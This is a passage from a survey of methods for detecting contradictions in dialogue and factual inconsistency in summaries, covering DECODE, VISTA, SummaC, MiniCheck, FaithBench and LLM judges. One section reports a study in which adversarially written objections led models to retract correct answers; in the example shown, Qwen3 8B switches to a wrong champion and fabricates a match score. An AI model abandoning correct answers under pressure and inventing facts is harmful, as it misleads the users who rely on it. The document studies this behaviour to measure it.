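They then trained one RoBERTa detector on DECODE and another on replies from these models, using the same number of examples for each. The second detector was never trained on replies from the model it was tested on. Random guessing would score 50%.

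| Detector's training data | Human-written contradictions | Model-written contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 95.2% | 54.0% to 65.5% |
| Model-written replies | 84.2% | 69.0% to 80.0% |

A detector that seemed almost perfect on human-written contradictions did little better than guessing on replies from some models. One difference is that models sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply, which did not happen in any of 200 sampled human-written cases.

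Model-written contradictions are also less clear. When at least one annotator saw a contradiction in a human-written reply, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for model-written replies. In one example, a speaker has just had a promising interview, and the model adds that it must have gone well because "they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction if both mentions refer to the same interview, but not if the second refers to a new one. The lower accuracy on model-written replies may therefore partly reflect uncertain labels.

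Synthetic data can make contradictions look easier to detect than they are. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write 6,130 contradictory dialogues and took the consistent ones from two existing collections of human conversation. Fine-tuning raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 63.8% to 97.4%. But because only the contradictory dialogues came from ChatGPT, the model may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. Wen and colleagues did not include consistent dialogues written by ChatGPT, which would have tested for this.

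### Large models as detectors

Newer detectors are often LLM judges, large language models prompted to grade another model's output. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) uses one to split a reply into separate claims and check each against a reference document and a list of claims from earlier turns. The judge then labels any claim it cannot verify as contradicted, lacking evidence, a matter of opinion or personal experience, or an admission that the speaker doesn't know.

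Lewis and colleagues tested how well VISTA finds contradictions in 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues from Sato and colleagues' collection. They compared the standard version with one that also shows the judge the full conversation when it checks the claims, and with a judge that grades the reply in one step.

| Judge | VISTA | VISTA with full conversation | One-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
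| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 81.8% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0% | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.6% | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Without the conversation, GPT-5 found only 15% of the contradictions. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a speaker who claims that their brother lives out of town and also that their brother lives in the city. The speaker could have two brothers, and only the conversation shows that both claims are about the same brother.

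This seems to conflict with DECODE, where reading the whole history did worse on real bots. Training may explain the difference. Nie and colleagues trained their detector on thousands of examples that crowdworkers wrote on request, so it could learn a shortcut. Lewis and colleagues gave their judges only instructions and a few examples, so the judges had little opportunity to learn a shortcut, and they needed information from the conversation.

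The list of earlier claims still helped the weaker judges. Removing it from the full-conversation version lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 77.0% to 66.4%, but GPT-5's only from 86.0% to 85.0%. As a one-step judge, Llama 3.1 8B caught 94% of the contradictions, but only because it called almost every reply contradictory.

### Training simulated people to stay in character

Researchers also use language models to play patients, students and other people, for example to train a tutoring system. These characters can change abruptly. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few turns of therapy.

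*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures consistency with an LLM judge and three scores. The first is the share of lines that fit the persona. The second is the share of lines that fit all of the speaker's earlier lines, so a single conflict makes a line fail, much as in DECODE. For the third, a model answers questions about the character twice, first from the persona and then from the conversation so far, and the score is the share of answers that match.

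The table gives the scores for Llama 8B before any extra training.

| Role | Lines that fit the persona | Lines that fit earlier lines | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 61.9% | 99.2% | 75.2% |
| Student | 82.4% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Patient | 65.7% | 68.1% | 77.9% |

The chat partner almost never contradicted its earlier lines, but more than a third of its lines did not fit its persona. A test that only checks for self-contradiction would therefore not detect a chat partner that consistently plays the wrong character.

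Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, with the first score as the reward. That score rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient, relative to the original model. As with DECODE's reranking, much of the evidence for the improvement comes from the measure used to produce it. People also rated ten conversations from the trained models, and their ratings supported the improvement.

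A character can score highly without being realistic, since a patient who repeated the same symptoms in every line would fit the persona perfectly. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes, such as a patient whose outlook gradually improves during therapy.

### When changing an answer is right

A speaker who answers 1912 and later says "I was wrong, it was 1915" has contradicted the earlier answer but also withdrawn it. A good test should allow corrections like this and changes the user has asked for, but should not allow a model to abandon a correct answer under pressure. A user who only asks "Are you sure?" gives the model a reason to check its answer, but no new evidence against it.

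Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested whether false objections could make models retract correct answers. They began with 73 questions from MT-Bench-101, an earlier test with prewritten objections. These objections worked in 20.6% of cases on Mistral 7B, but in at most 1.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models.

Huang and colleagues then trained a small model to write more effective objections, rewarding it when the other model admitted a mistake. A single objection now succeeded in 58.0% of cases with Mistral 7B, 46.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and 18.3% with Qwen3 32B, the most resistant model. Many of the objections repeated the model's answer and flatly declared it wrong.

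In one conversation, Qwen3 8B correctly answered that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open. It kept this answer when the user first objected. When the user then claimed to have seen Alexander Zverev listed as the winner on an official website, the model apologised, named Zverev as the champion and fabricated a score for the final.

The low scores on the prewritten objections had therefore made the newer models look more stable than they were. However, the higher rates do not show how often ordinary users would cause a retraction, because Huang and colleagues trained the objecting model on the same 73 questions and rewarded it for success. The test also includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect result, even though it would also never correct its mistakes.

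In *SKG-Eval*, Shil and Samui (2026) try to separate contradictions from permitted changes. Their system uses a language model to convert each turn of a conversation into triples, similar to those in Dialogue NLI, and stores them in a graph with their turn numbers. Fixed rules then compare new triples with old ones to find negations, opposites, different numbers and conflicting values of a property that can have only one. If an assistant first says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later that it has no effect, the negation rule reports a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95. The system also shows which two statements conflict.

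Before making these comparisons, the system checks whether the user has asked for a change. In one example, a coffee brand's slogan is about fuelling the day, and the user asks to change it to one about relaxing. The system leaves the old slogan out of the comparison for that turn, so the assistant can use the new one without penalty.

This exemption depends on the user's message, so it does not cover an assistant that corrects its own mistake unprompted. It also lasts for only one turn. As Shil and Samui describe the procedure, the system then resumes comparing responses with the old slogan, so it could report a contradiction if the assistant mentions the new slogan again.

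The evidence that it works is also limited. Shil and Samui built six test conversations, each testing one mechanism in their system, and only one involves a permitted change. They report an average F1 of 79.8% for detecting the five kinds of contradiction or drift, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4o given the whole history, but give no separate score for permitted changes. They list misreading requests for a change as one of the system's main types of error.

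## Checking a summary against its source

A detector for summaries has to catch unsupported additions as well as contradictions, because a summary should contain only information from its source. In dialogue, a chatbot can add new information as long as it does not conflict with earlier lines.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) give an example in *FEQA* of a summary that contradicts its source. The source was a news article about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898 and died shortly after turning 117. A model's summary gave her date of birth as the date of her death.

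A summary can add a true detail that is not in its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the election in 2016. The year is right but does not appear in the article, so this detail is factually inconsistent with the source.

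Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles. Four were written by models, and the fifth was the journalist's one-sentence introduction. The annotators distinguished between misuse of information in the article and information added from outside it. Such misuse does not always contradict the article. For example, one model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not establish whether he had ever held it.

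The table shows the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

| Writer | Misused material | Outside material | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 16.9% to 19.9% | 63.3% to 71.5% | 73.1% to 79.3% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists added outside material as often as the models did, presumably from their own knowledge. Models trained on such introductions learn to add details too, but these are usually wrong. The best model added unsupported content to 73.1% of its summaries, and all three annotators confirmed that the added content was true in only 7.8% of its summaries.

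Researchers disagree about whether true additions are acceptable. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they improve the summary. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, want the source to entail everything in the summary, so they count a sentence as an error even if an NLI model would label it neutral. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate label for sentences that annotators can verify only with outside knowledge, and annotators must cite a reliable web page for each.

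### A first attempt with NLI

If a source must entail its summary, an NLI model seems the natural detector. Falke and colleagues scored each summary sentence by the highest entailment probability it received from any source sentence, then averaged over the n summary sentences:

score = (1/n) × sum over summary sentences s of max N(d, s),

where N(d, s) is the probability that source sentence d entails s. They used this score to choose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 news articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. That is a difference of only three summaries, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the method clearly did not help.

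In one case, the source sentence was about a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser, which had opened for inspection the day after his death. All five NLI models tested gave a probability of at least 96% to the claim that the home "was built for inspection". Falke and colleagues suspect that NLI models rely too much on shared words.

### FactCC: learning from corrupted sentences

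In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on news articles instead of NLI pairs. To avoid the cost of human labels, they wrote a program that takes a random sentence from an article and alters it. Translating the sentence into another language and back gives a paraphrase, which counts as consistent. Swapping a name, number or pronoun, or adding or removing "not", gives an inconsistent version. For example, the program changed a debt of $12.6 million to $3.45 million.

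They trained BERT on about a million of these examples, each paired with the full article. The resulting detector, FactCC, reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real summaries that Kryściński and colleagues had labelled themselves. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 52%.

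A version of FactCC that also highlights the suspect words detected a subtle error in a summary about the blues singer B.B. King. Publicist Angela Moore had told reporters that King was back home with his grandchildren, but the summary described Moore as being at home.

But FactCC can learn only the kinds of error that the program creates. The swapped names and numbers come from the same article, so the training data contain few errors that add outside information. Some corruptions are also implausible, such as changing a football coach's name to "Bordeaux". Goyal and Durrett (2021) found in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* that simple artificial errors do not resemble the errors in BBC-style summaries. Kryściński and colleagues report that most of FactCC's mistakes involved failures of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce with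 rules.

### Asking both texts the same question

Another approach turns the summary into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the source "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary "The Knicks beat the Bucks."

1. A program selects a phrase from the summary, "the Bucks".
2. A question-writing model produces a question with that answer: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
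3. A question-answering model reads the source and answers "the Rockets".
4. A comparison of the two answers gives a score of 0.20, which indicates an inconsistency.

The summary's score is the average over all its questions.

Comparing the answers in the last step is difficult because the same answer can be worded in different ways. FEQA, built by Durmus and colleagues, uses F1, here calculated from the words that two answers share. "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" score no more than 0.5, although both name the same person. Mismatches like this affected 16% of the 100 questions that Durmus and colleagues checked by hand. In 14%, the question-answering model misjudged whether the source contained an answer.

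Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, also generate questions from the source and check whether the summary can answer them. These questions test whether the summary covers the important points, so an accurate summary can lose marks for leaving something out. Without them, the metric's correlation with human ratings of consistency rose from 0.44 to 0.47.

Fabbri and colleagues tested each component separately and found that clumsy questions can work better than fluent ones. One summary said that the former footballer Paul Merson was unhappy about Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The fluent question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" got the answer "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored only 0.30 against "Andros Townsend's call-up". A longer, ungrammatical question that repeated more of the summary got "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1.00. They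 also found that asking only about names lowered balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 66.4%, because a summary contained only about three names.

These details may explain why early studies disagreed about which approach was better. Durmus and colleagues found that FEQA's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.32 on one set of news summaries and 0.26 on another, while an NLI model's scores barely correlated with them. Maynez and colleagues, who used different models for both methods, found correlations of 0.43 for NLI and 0.04 for the question-based method. They noticed that a question can repeat an unsupported detail from the summary and still get the expected answer from the source.

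### SummaC's score matrix

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, returned to NLI. In their example, a four-sentence document supports only the first two sentences of a three-sentence summary. When they gave an NLI model the full document and the full summary, it assigned a probability of 0.91 to entailment.

NLI models learn mostly from short texts. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, cite average premise lengths of 16 to 80 tokens in common NLI datasets, compared with 439 for the documents in one collection of news summaries. But length cannot fully explain the failure on a document of four sentences. The summary also makes several claims, and the model gives them all a single probability, so it may miss an unsupported sentence when two others are well supported.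 On longer documents, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite error, where most supported sentences scored near zero.

Laban and colleagues therefore paired every document sentence with every summary sentence. These are the entailment probabilities for their example.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
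| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Column maximum** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The maximum in each column is the strongest support for that summary sentence. The summary's score is the average of the maxima:

(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67.

Without the third sentence, the score would be 0.985.

Falke and colleagues had used the same calculation without success. It needs no training beyond that of the NLI model, but the average can hide an error in a long summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth, unsupported sentence scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89.

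A low score can mean either that the summary contradicts the source or that it adds something the source doesn't mention. In the basketball example, the sentence about the Rockets gets an entailment score of 0.03 and the one about the fans gets 0.08, so the maximum comes from the irrelevant sentence. The NLI model also gives the Rockets pair a 0.90 probability of contradiction, but SummaC does not use that probability. When Laban and colleagues added the contradiction and neutral probabilities to the trained version described next, its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 74.0%.

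### The trained version

A column's maximum is a single score, so one mistakenly high score can make a false sentence look supported. The trained version of SummaC uses the whole column. It divides the range of scores into equal intervals, called bins, and counts how many scores fall into each. With five bins, the columns above become these histograms.

| Score range | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
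|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The actual system has 50 bins, each 0.02 wide. A single convolution layer, which here amounts to one learned weight per bin, multiplies each bin's count by its weight and adds the results. It applies the same weights to every summary sentence, and the system averages the resulting scores. Because the layer has so few weights, 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples were enough to train it.

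### Results on six datasets

Laban and colleagues tested detectors on a combination of six existing datasets of human-labelled news summaries. The share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6% across the datasets, so they measured balanced accuracy. They set a separate threshold for each detector on each dataset, using other labelled examples from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Consistent summaries | FactCC | QuestEval | SummaC, untrained | SummaC, trained |
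|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 49.8% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 70.4% | 64.7% |
| XSumFaith | 10.2% | 57.6% | 62.1% | 58.4% | 66.4% |
| Polytope | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.3% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| FactCC's test set | 85.0% | 75.9% | 66.6% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| SummEval | 90.6% | 60.1% | 72.5% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| FRANK | 33.2% | 59.4% | 82.1% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| **Average** | | **62.8%** | **69.4%** | **72.1%** | **74.4%** |

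In 2021, the trained version of SummaC scored 74.4%, five points above QuestEval, the best earlier method. It processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with QuestEval's 23. FactCC scored far higher on its own test set than on others. SummaC's highest score was also on that set, perhaps because its training examples came from FactCC.

QuestEval's lead on Polytope may come from a fault in the labels. Laban and colleagues counted summaries with omissions as inconsistent, and QuestEval penalises omissions. Fabbri and colleagues relabelled these summaries as consistent. They did the same for some summaries that Polytope's annotators had marked for additions but that mostly copied the source. In their tests on the new labels, the trained SummaC scored 76.0% on Polytope and QuestEval scored 73.1%.

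QAFactEval averaged 77.8% across all six datasets, again with the new labels, and the trained SummaC averaged 74.3%. A combination of the two, trained on human labels, averaged 79.5%, so the two methods evidently catch somewhat different errors.

### Text length or a better NLI model?

Laban and colleagues attribute the earlier failures of NLI to texts of the wrong length. Their tests support this for one NLI model but not for another. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of the untrained version. The VitaminC dataset pairs claims with closely matched evidence from Wikipedia, only some of which supports the claim.

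| Document | Summary | NLI model trained on MultiNLI | NLI model trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole | Sentence by sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Sentence by sentence | Whole | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Sentence by sentence | Sentence by sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting both texts gained 14 points with the first model but no points with the second. The trained version scored best when the document was split into two-sentence blocks (74.7%), slightly ahead of single sentences (74.4%).

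The choice of NLI model mattered at least as much. The untrained version scored only 56.9% with an older network trained on SNLI, one of the kinds Falke and colleagues had used. A larger and newer model trained on SNLI reached 66.6%, well below the 72.1% achieved by training on MultiNLI and VitaminC. As in dialogue, training on SNLI's photo captions transferred poorly to other kinds of text.

### Claims that need several source sentences

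SummaC gives a summary sentence a high score only if a single document sentence supports it. Yet Zhang and colleagues estimate that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine material from more than one document sentence. In their example, a summary includes the claims that Lufthansa has launched a new legal challenge against a strike by its pilots and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The legal challenge is in one sentence of the article and the pilots' strike is in another, so neither sentence fully supports the first claim. Nothing in the article supports the figure of 1,000 flights.

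Larger fixed blocks help only if the relevant sentences are close together, and in at least half of these cases they were not within five sentences of each other. Zhang and colleagues' method, InFusE, instead ranks the document sentences by relevance and adds them to the premise one at a time until the probability of "neutral" stops falling. A variant also splits the summary sentence into simpler claims, which in this example separates the legal challenge from the cancellations.

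The comparison covered summaries of news, meetings, scientific papers and government reports. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a consistent summary above an inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50%. InFusE averaged 65.8%, the untrained SummaC 63.8% and the trained SummaC 60.5%. The training that had helped SummaC on news therefore made it worse on this wider range of texts. On meetings, the untrained SummaC scored 48.2% and InFusE 52.2%, so neither did much better than guessing.

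### Disagreement among annotators

A detector's accuracy score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Kryściński and colleagues gave up on collecting a larger test set from crowdworkers because the workers disagreed too often. In a smaller experiment, the workers' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was only 0.16, and rose to 0.25 when they saw FactCC's highlights. Falke and colleagues found that combining the labels of nine workers gave a kappa of 0.74 with expert labels, and that adding more workers improved agreement little.

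Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine datasets and found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in two of them. For 98 of these summaries, the two datasets were XSumFaith and FRANK, both in SummaC's benchmark, so a detector cannot match both labels.

It is not always clear whether a source supports a summary sentence, so *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) adds a category for sentences whose ambiguity makes them hard to judge. An annotator for *Averaging Bias* (2026) relabelled samples from four collections sentence by sentence. Unclear or incomplete sentences made up 2% to 11% of the samples from three collections and 54% of the sample from the fourth.

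### Datasets from older summarisers

Tang and colleagues also grouped summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest group contains mainly models from before BERT, and the newest includes BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

| Detector | Oldest summarisers | Early transformer models | Newest summarisers |
|---|---|---|---|
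| SummaC, untrained | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| SummaC, trained | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |

Older models made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves, and detectors catch these more easily. About 70% of the test summaries in this collection came from the oldest group, so an overall average mostly reflects those errors. On BBC articles, the age of the summariser made no consistent difference.

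These figures also rely on a separate pass mark for each dataset and group of summarisers. With a single pass mark for all the newest summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the trained SummaC's score fell from 70.3% to 61.0%. Someone checking summaries from a new source, without labelled examples to set the pass mark, could expect a result closer to 61.0%.

All the summarisers in this comparison are much older than today's large language models. Later work, such as the detector MiniCheck and the benchmark FaithBench, covers summaries written by these newer models. Researchers still use the older summaries, however. *Rating Roulette* (2025), for example, tests LLM judges on SummaC's benchmark.

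## Checking summaries written by large language models

Large language models make fewer errors in summaries than older models did. Maynez and colleagues found that at least 73% of the summaries by each of four models from 2020 or earlier misused material from the article or added material from outside it. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested twelve large language models on 150 articles and found errors in 7% to 15% of each model's summaries. The comparison is rough, because the older models were trained on summaries in which journalists had added outside details, and Tamber and colleagues used an LLM judge to count errors.

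Rare errors are harder to count. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, and that a detector flags 80% of the faulty summaries and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 summaries correctly and 95 wrongly, which gives an estimated error rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. The detector's balanced accuracy is 85%, about the same as that of the best detectors described below.

### MiniCheck and errors that span several sentences

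The remaining errors can also be subtle. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker says that some airlines will describe both weather and labour problems as out of their control. Another accepts this excuse for weather but not for labour. A model's summary reports the airlines' argument about both and adds "but experts disagree", which is wrong about the weather. To catch this error, a detector has to treat weather and labour as separate claims and combine what the two speakers say.

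FactCC's artificial errors, such as a swapped number, change one sentence at a time. The training examples for MiniCheck are harder:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only when read together. For the fact that a mayor was born in Leeds, these could be "The mayor was born in the same city as her father" and "Her father was born in Leeds".
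3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences and therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences, then checks that the fact has lost its support.

The same claim appears with documents that support it and documents that don't, so a detector cannot learn to judge the claim by its wording alone, which DECODE's whole-history detector seems to have done. Tang, Laban and Durrett made further examples from real documents by removing sentences one at a time. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 existing NLI pairs.

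MiniCheck was tested on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets of human-labelled statements, most of them written by language models. Four of the datasets contain summaries, and the others include answers to search queries and claims from Wikipedia. Unlike Laban and colleagues' tests, this one used the same pass mark for every dataset. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3% and well above the untrained SummaC's 67.9% and the trained version's 62.1%. Checking all 13,000 test cases cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

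Splitting each sentence into separate facts before the check did not help much, although the airline example suggests it would. It raised GPT-4's score to 75.6% and lowered MiniCheck's to 73.3%.

### Old and new summaries compared

Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5 and on three collections of summaries by large language models. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy when it processed the whole summary at once. AlignScore was trained on several existing tasks that compare texts. HHEM is a detector from Vectara, the company where several of the researchers work. The MiniCheck model is a later version with 7 billion parameters.

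| Detector | BART, PEGASUS and T5 | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM 2.1, open version | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

AlignScore did little better than guessing on the newer summaries. HHEM's score also fell on RAGTruth, even though it was trained on other examples from that collection. But MiniCheck and GPT-4o did about as well on RAGTruth as on the older summaries. FaithBench was the only benchmark on which all five detectors did much worse.

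### FaithBench

FaithBench contains 750 summaries. Ten language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, each summarised the same 75 articles. Human annotators marked the words that the article did not support and gave each marked passage one of three labels:

- "Unwanted" means that the passage contradicts the article or has no support.
- "Benign" means that the passage is missing from the article but agrees with general knowledge. The year 2016 in the summary about Zac Goldsmith would be an example.
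- "Questionable" means that the right classification is unclear.

Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators chose. They labelled 396 summaries unwanted, 84 benign, 67 questionable and 203 consistent.

In the original FaithBench evaluation, even the best detectors scored about 50%. That figure does not describe ordinary summaries, because FaithBench uses articles for which existing detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, often disagreed about the summaries. For example, two detectors that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors disagree on 18% of summaries (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Exactly one is right in each disagreement, so each scores 50% on those summaries.

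FaithBench used more than two detectors and selected whole articles, so the effect is less exact. Detectors that were not used in the selection, such as AlignScore and MiniCheck, also did badly, which suggests that the articles themselves are difficult.

The score also depends on how researchers treat the labels. The original evaluation used the worst label any annotator gave each summary, and counted benign summaries as consistent and questionable ones as errors. Tamber and colleagues excluded both groups from the scores in the table.

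### FaithJudge: showing the judge other summaries

In the same paper, Tamber and colleagues introduced FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge annotated summaries of an article before the judge grades a new summary of that article. The annotations include the marked words, the relevant parts of the article and the labels. In the main test, the judge received nine of an article's ten summaries with their annotations and graded the tenth.

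The best judge was o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model at its high-effort setting. It flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones:

balanced accuracy = (81.3% + 86.7%) / 2 = 84.0%.

Without the annotations, the same model had scored at most 68.8%. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 61%, so a weak judge may be unable to use the examples.

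The 84.0% figure excludes the 151 benign and questionable summaries. FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 benign summaries and flagged the rest. When Tamber and colleagues added a separate label for benign summaries, FaithJudge applied it correctly to only ten of them. Its balanced accuracy was 77.6% on a slightly different selection that included all the labels and counted benign and questionable summaries as errors.

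The annotations are specific to each article, so FaithJudge can test a new model on old articles but cannot check a new article until people have annotated some summaries of it. Until then, the judge has to work without examples, which lowers its accuracy by an amount that depends on the article. On RAGTruth's summaries, the annotations raised o3-mini-high's score only from 80.3% to 84.9%. On FaithBench, more examples helped the judge catch more faulty summaries but also caused slightly more false alarms.

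If several models misread the same passage, the judge can use the annotations to spot the error. However, a later model may make a mistake that none of the annotated summaries contains. The main test provides little evidence about this risk because all ten models were of a similar generation.

### The choice of judge and its instructions

Error rates for the same text can vary widely depending on which model judges it. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, including summaries and answers to questions. Gemini's error rate was 6.1% when it graded itself, 10.2% when o3-mini-high was the judge and 13.9% when Llama 4 Maverick was. The rankings of models varied less than the error rates. All three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, and Gemini ranked itself second, behind o3-mini-high.

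The wording of the grading prompt also affects the grades a model gives. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five versions of each grading prompt, with "understandable" in one version, for example, and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. A model's grades agreed with a kappa of 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated, but an average of 0.24 across the different wordings. People given the reworded instructions were much more consistent, at 0.80.

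The most stable task was judging whether an answer follows from supplied evidence, which is also the task closest to checking a summary against its source. Kappa averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi K2.5. Grades for summary quality were less stable. On SummEval, one of the datasets in SummaC's benchmark, rewording the prompt changed the ranking positions of the tested models in 40% of comparisons. These grades also cover qualities such as fluency, so the instability may not come from judgements of factual consistency.

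Subasic and colleagues suggest asking for a grade in several wordings and using the grade that more than half of them produce. With five wordings, this matched human grades better than averaging did on three datasets. However, the method leaves out cases without a majority. When they used the average grade for those cases, the method did worse than averaging on two of the three datasets, so much of its benefit seems to come from dropping difficult cases.

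A judge's grade may also leave out some of the information inside the model. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested this on SummEval with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. They trained a simple classifier to predict expert ratings from each model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading the summary. The table shows agreement with the experts on factual consistency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

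| Judge | Its own grade | Prediction from its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The activations did better than the grades on most of the qualities tested, but on factual consistency they did better for only one model. The classifier also had the advantage of learning from 1,280 summaries with expert ratings. Summaries of the same articles appeared in both training and testing, so it may partly have learned which articles or summarisers tend to receive low ratings.

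### Adding errors step by step

A good detector should score a text lower as it gets worse. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested this with answers to 100 questions, using correct reference answers in place of source documents. A language model paraphrased each reference answer and then added errors in four steps.

One question is from whom the United States won its independence. The correct version dates the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776. The first altered version changes the date to August 5, the next also changes the year to 1781, and the third calls the federal holiday an "unofficial event". Only the last version replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

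Gharsallah and colleagues compared LLM judges with methods that split both the summary and the text it is checked against into claims, then check the claims one by one. They used Kendall's tau to measure whether each method's scores were in the right order, with −1 meaning a perfect order. The judges scored between −0.70 and −0.86, and the claim-by-claim methods between −0.94 and −0.96. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a judge, and −0.94 when it only split the texts and an NLI model compared the claims.

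The test suits the claim-by-claim methods because they count false claims, and each step makes more claims false. A judge might reasonably be more lenient, since the first three altered versions in the example keep the reference to British rule and so still answer the question correctly. The judges were also open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest judges of 2026.

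Some of the altered answers contradict themselves as well as the reference. The first version dates the declaration to August 5 but still places Congress's vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". A careful judge could detect this error without seeing the correct answer.

### When people add background knowledge

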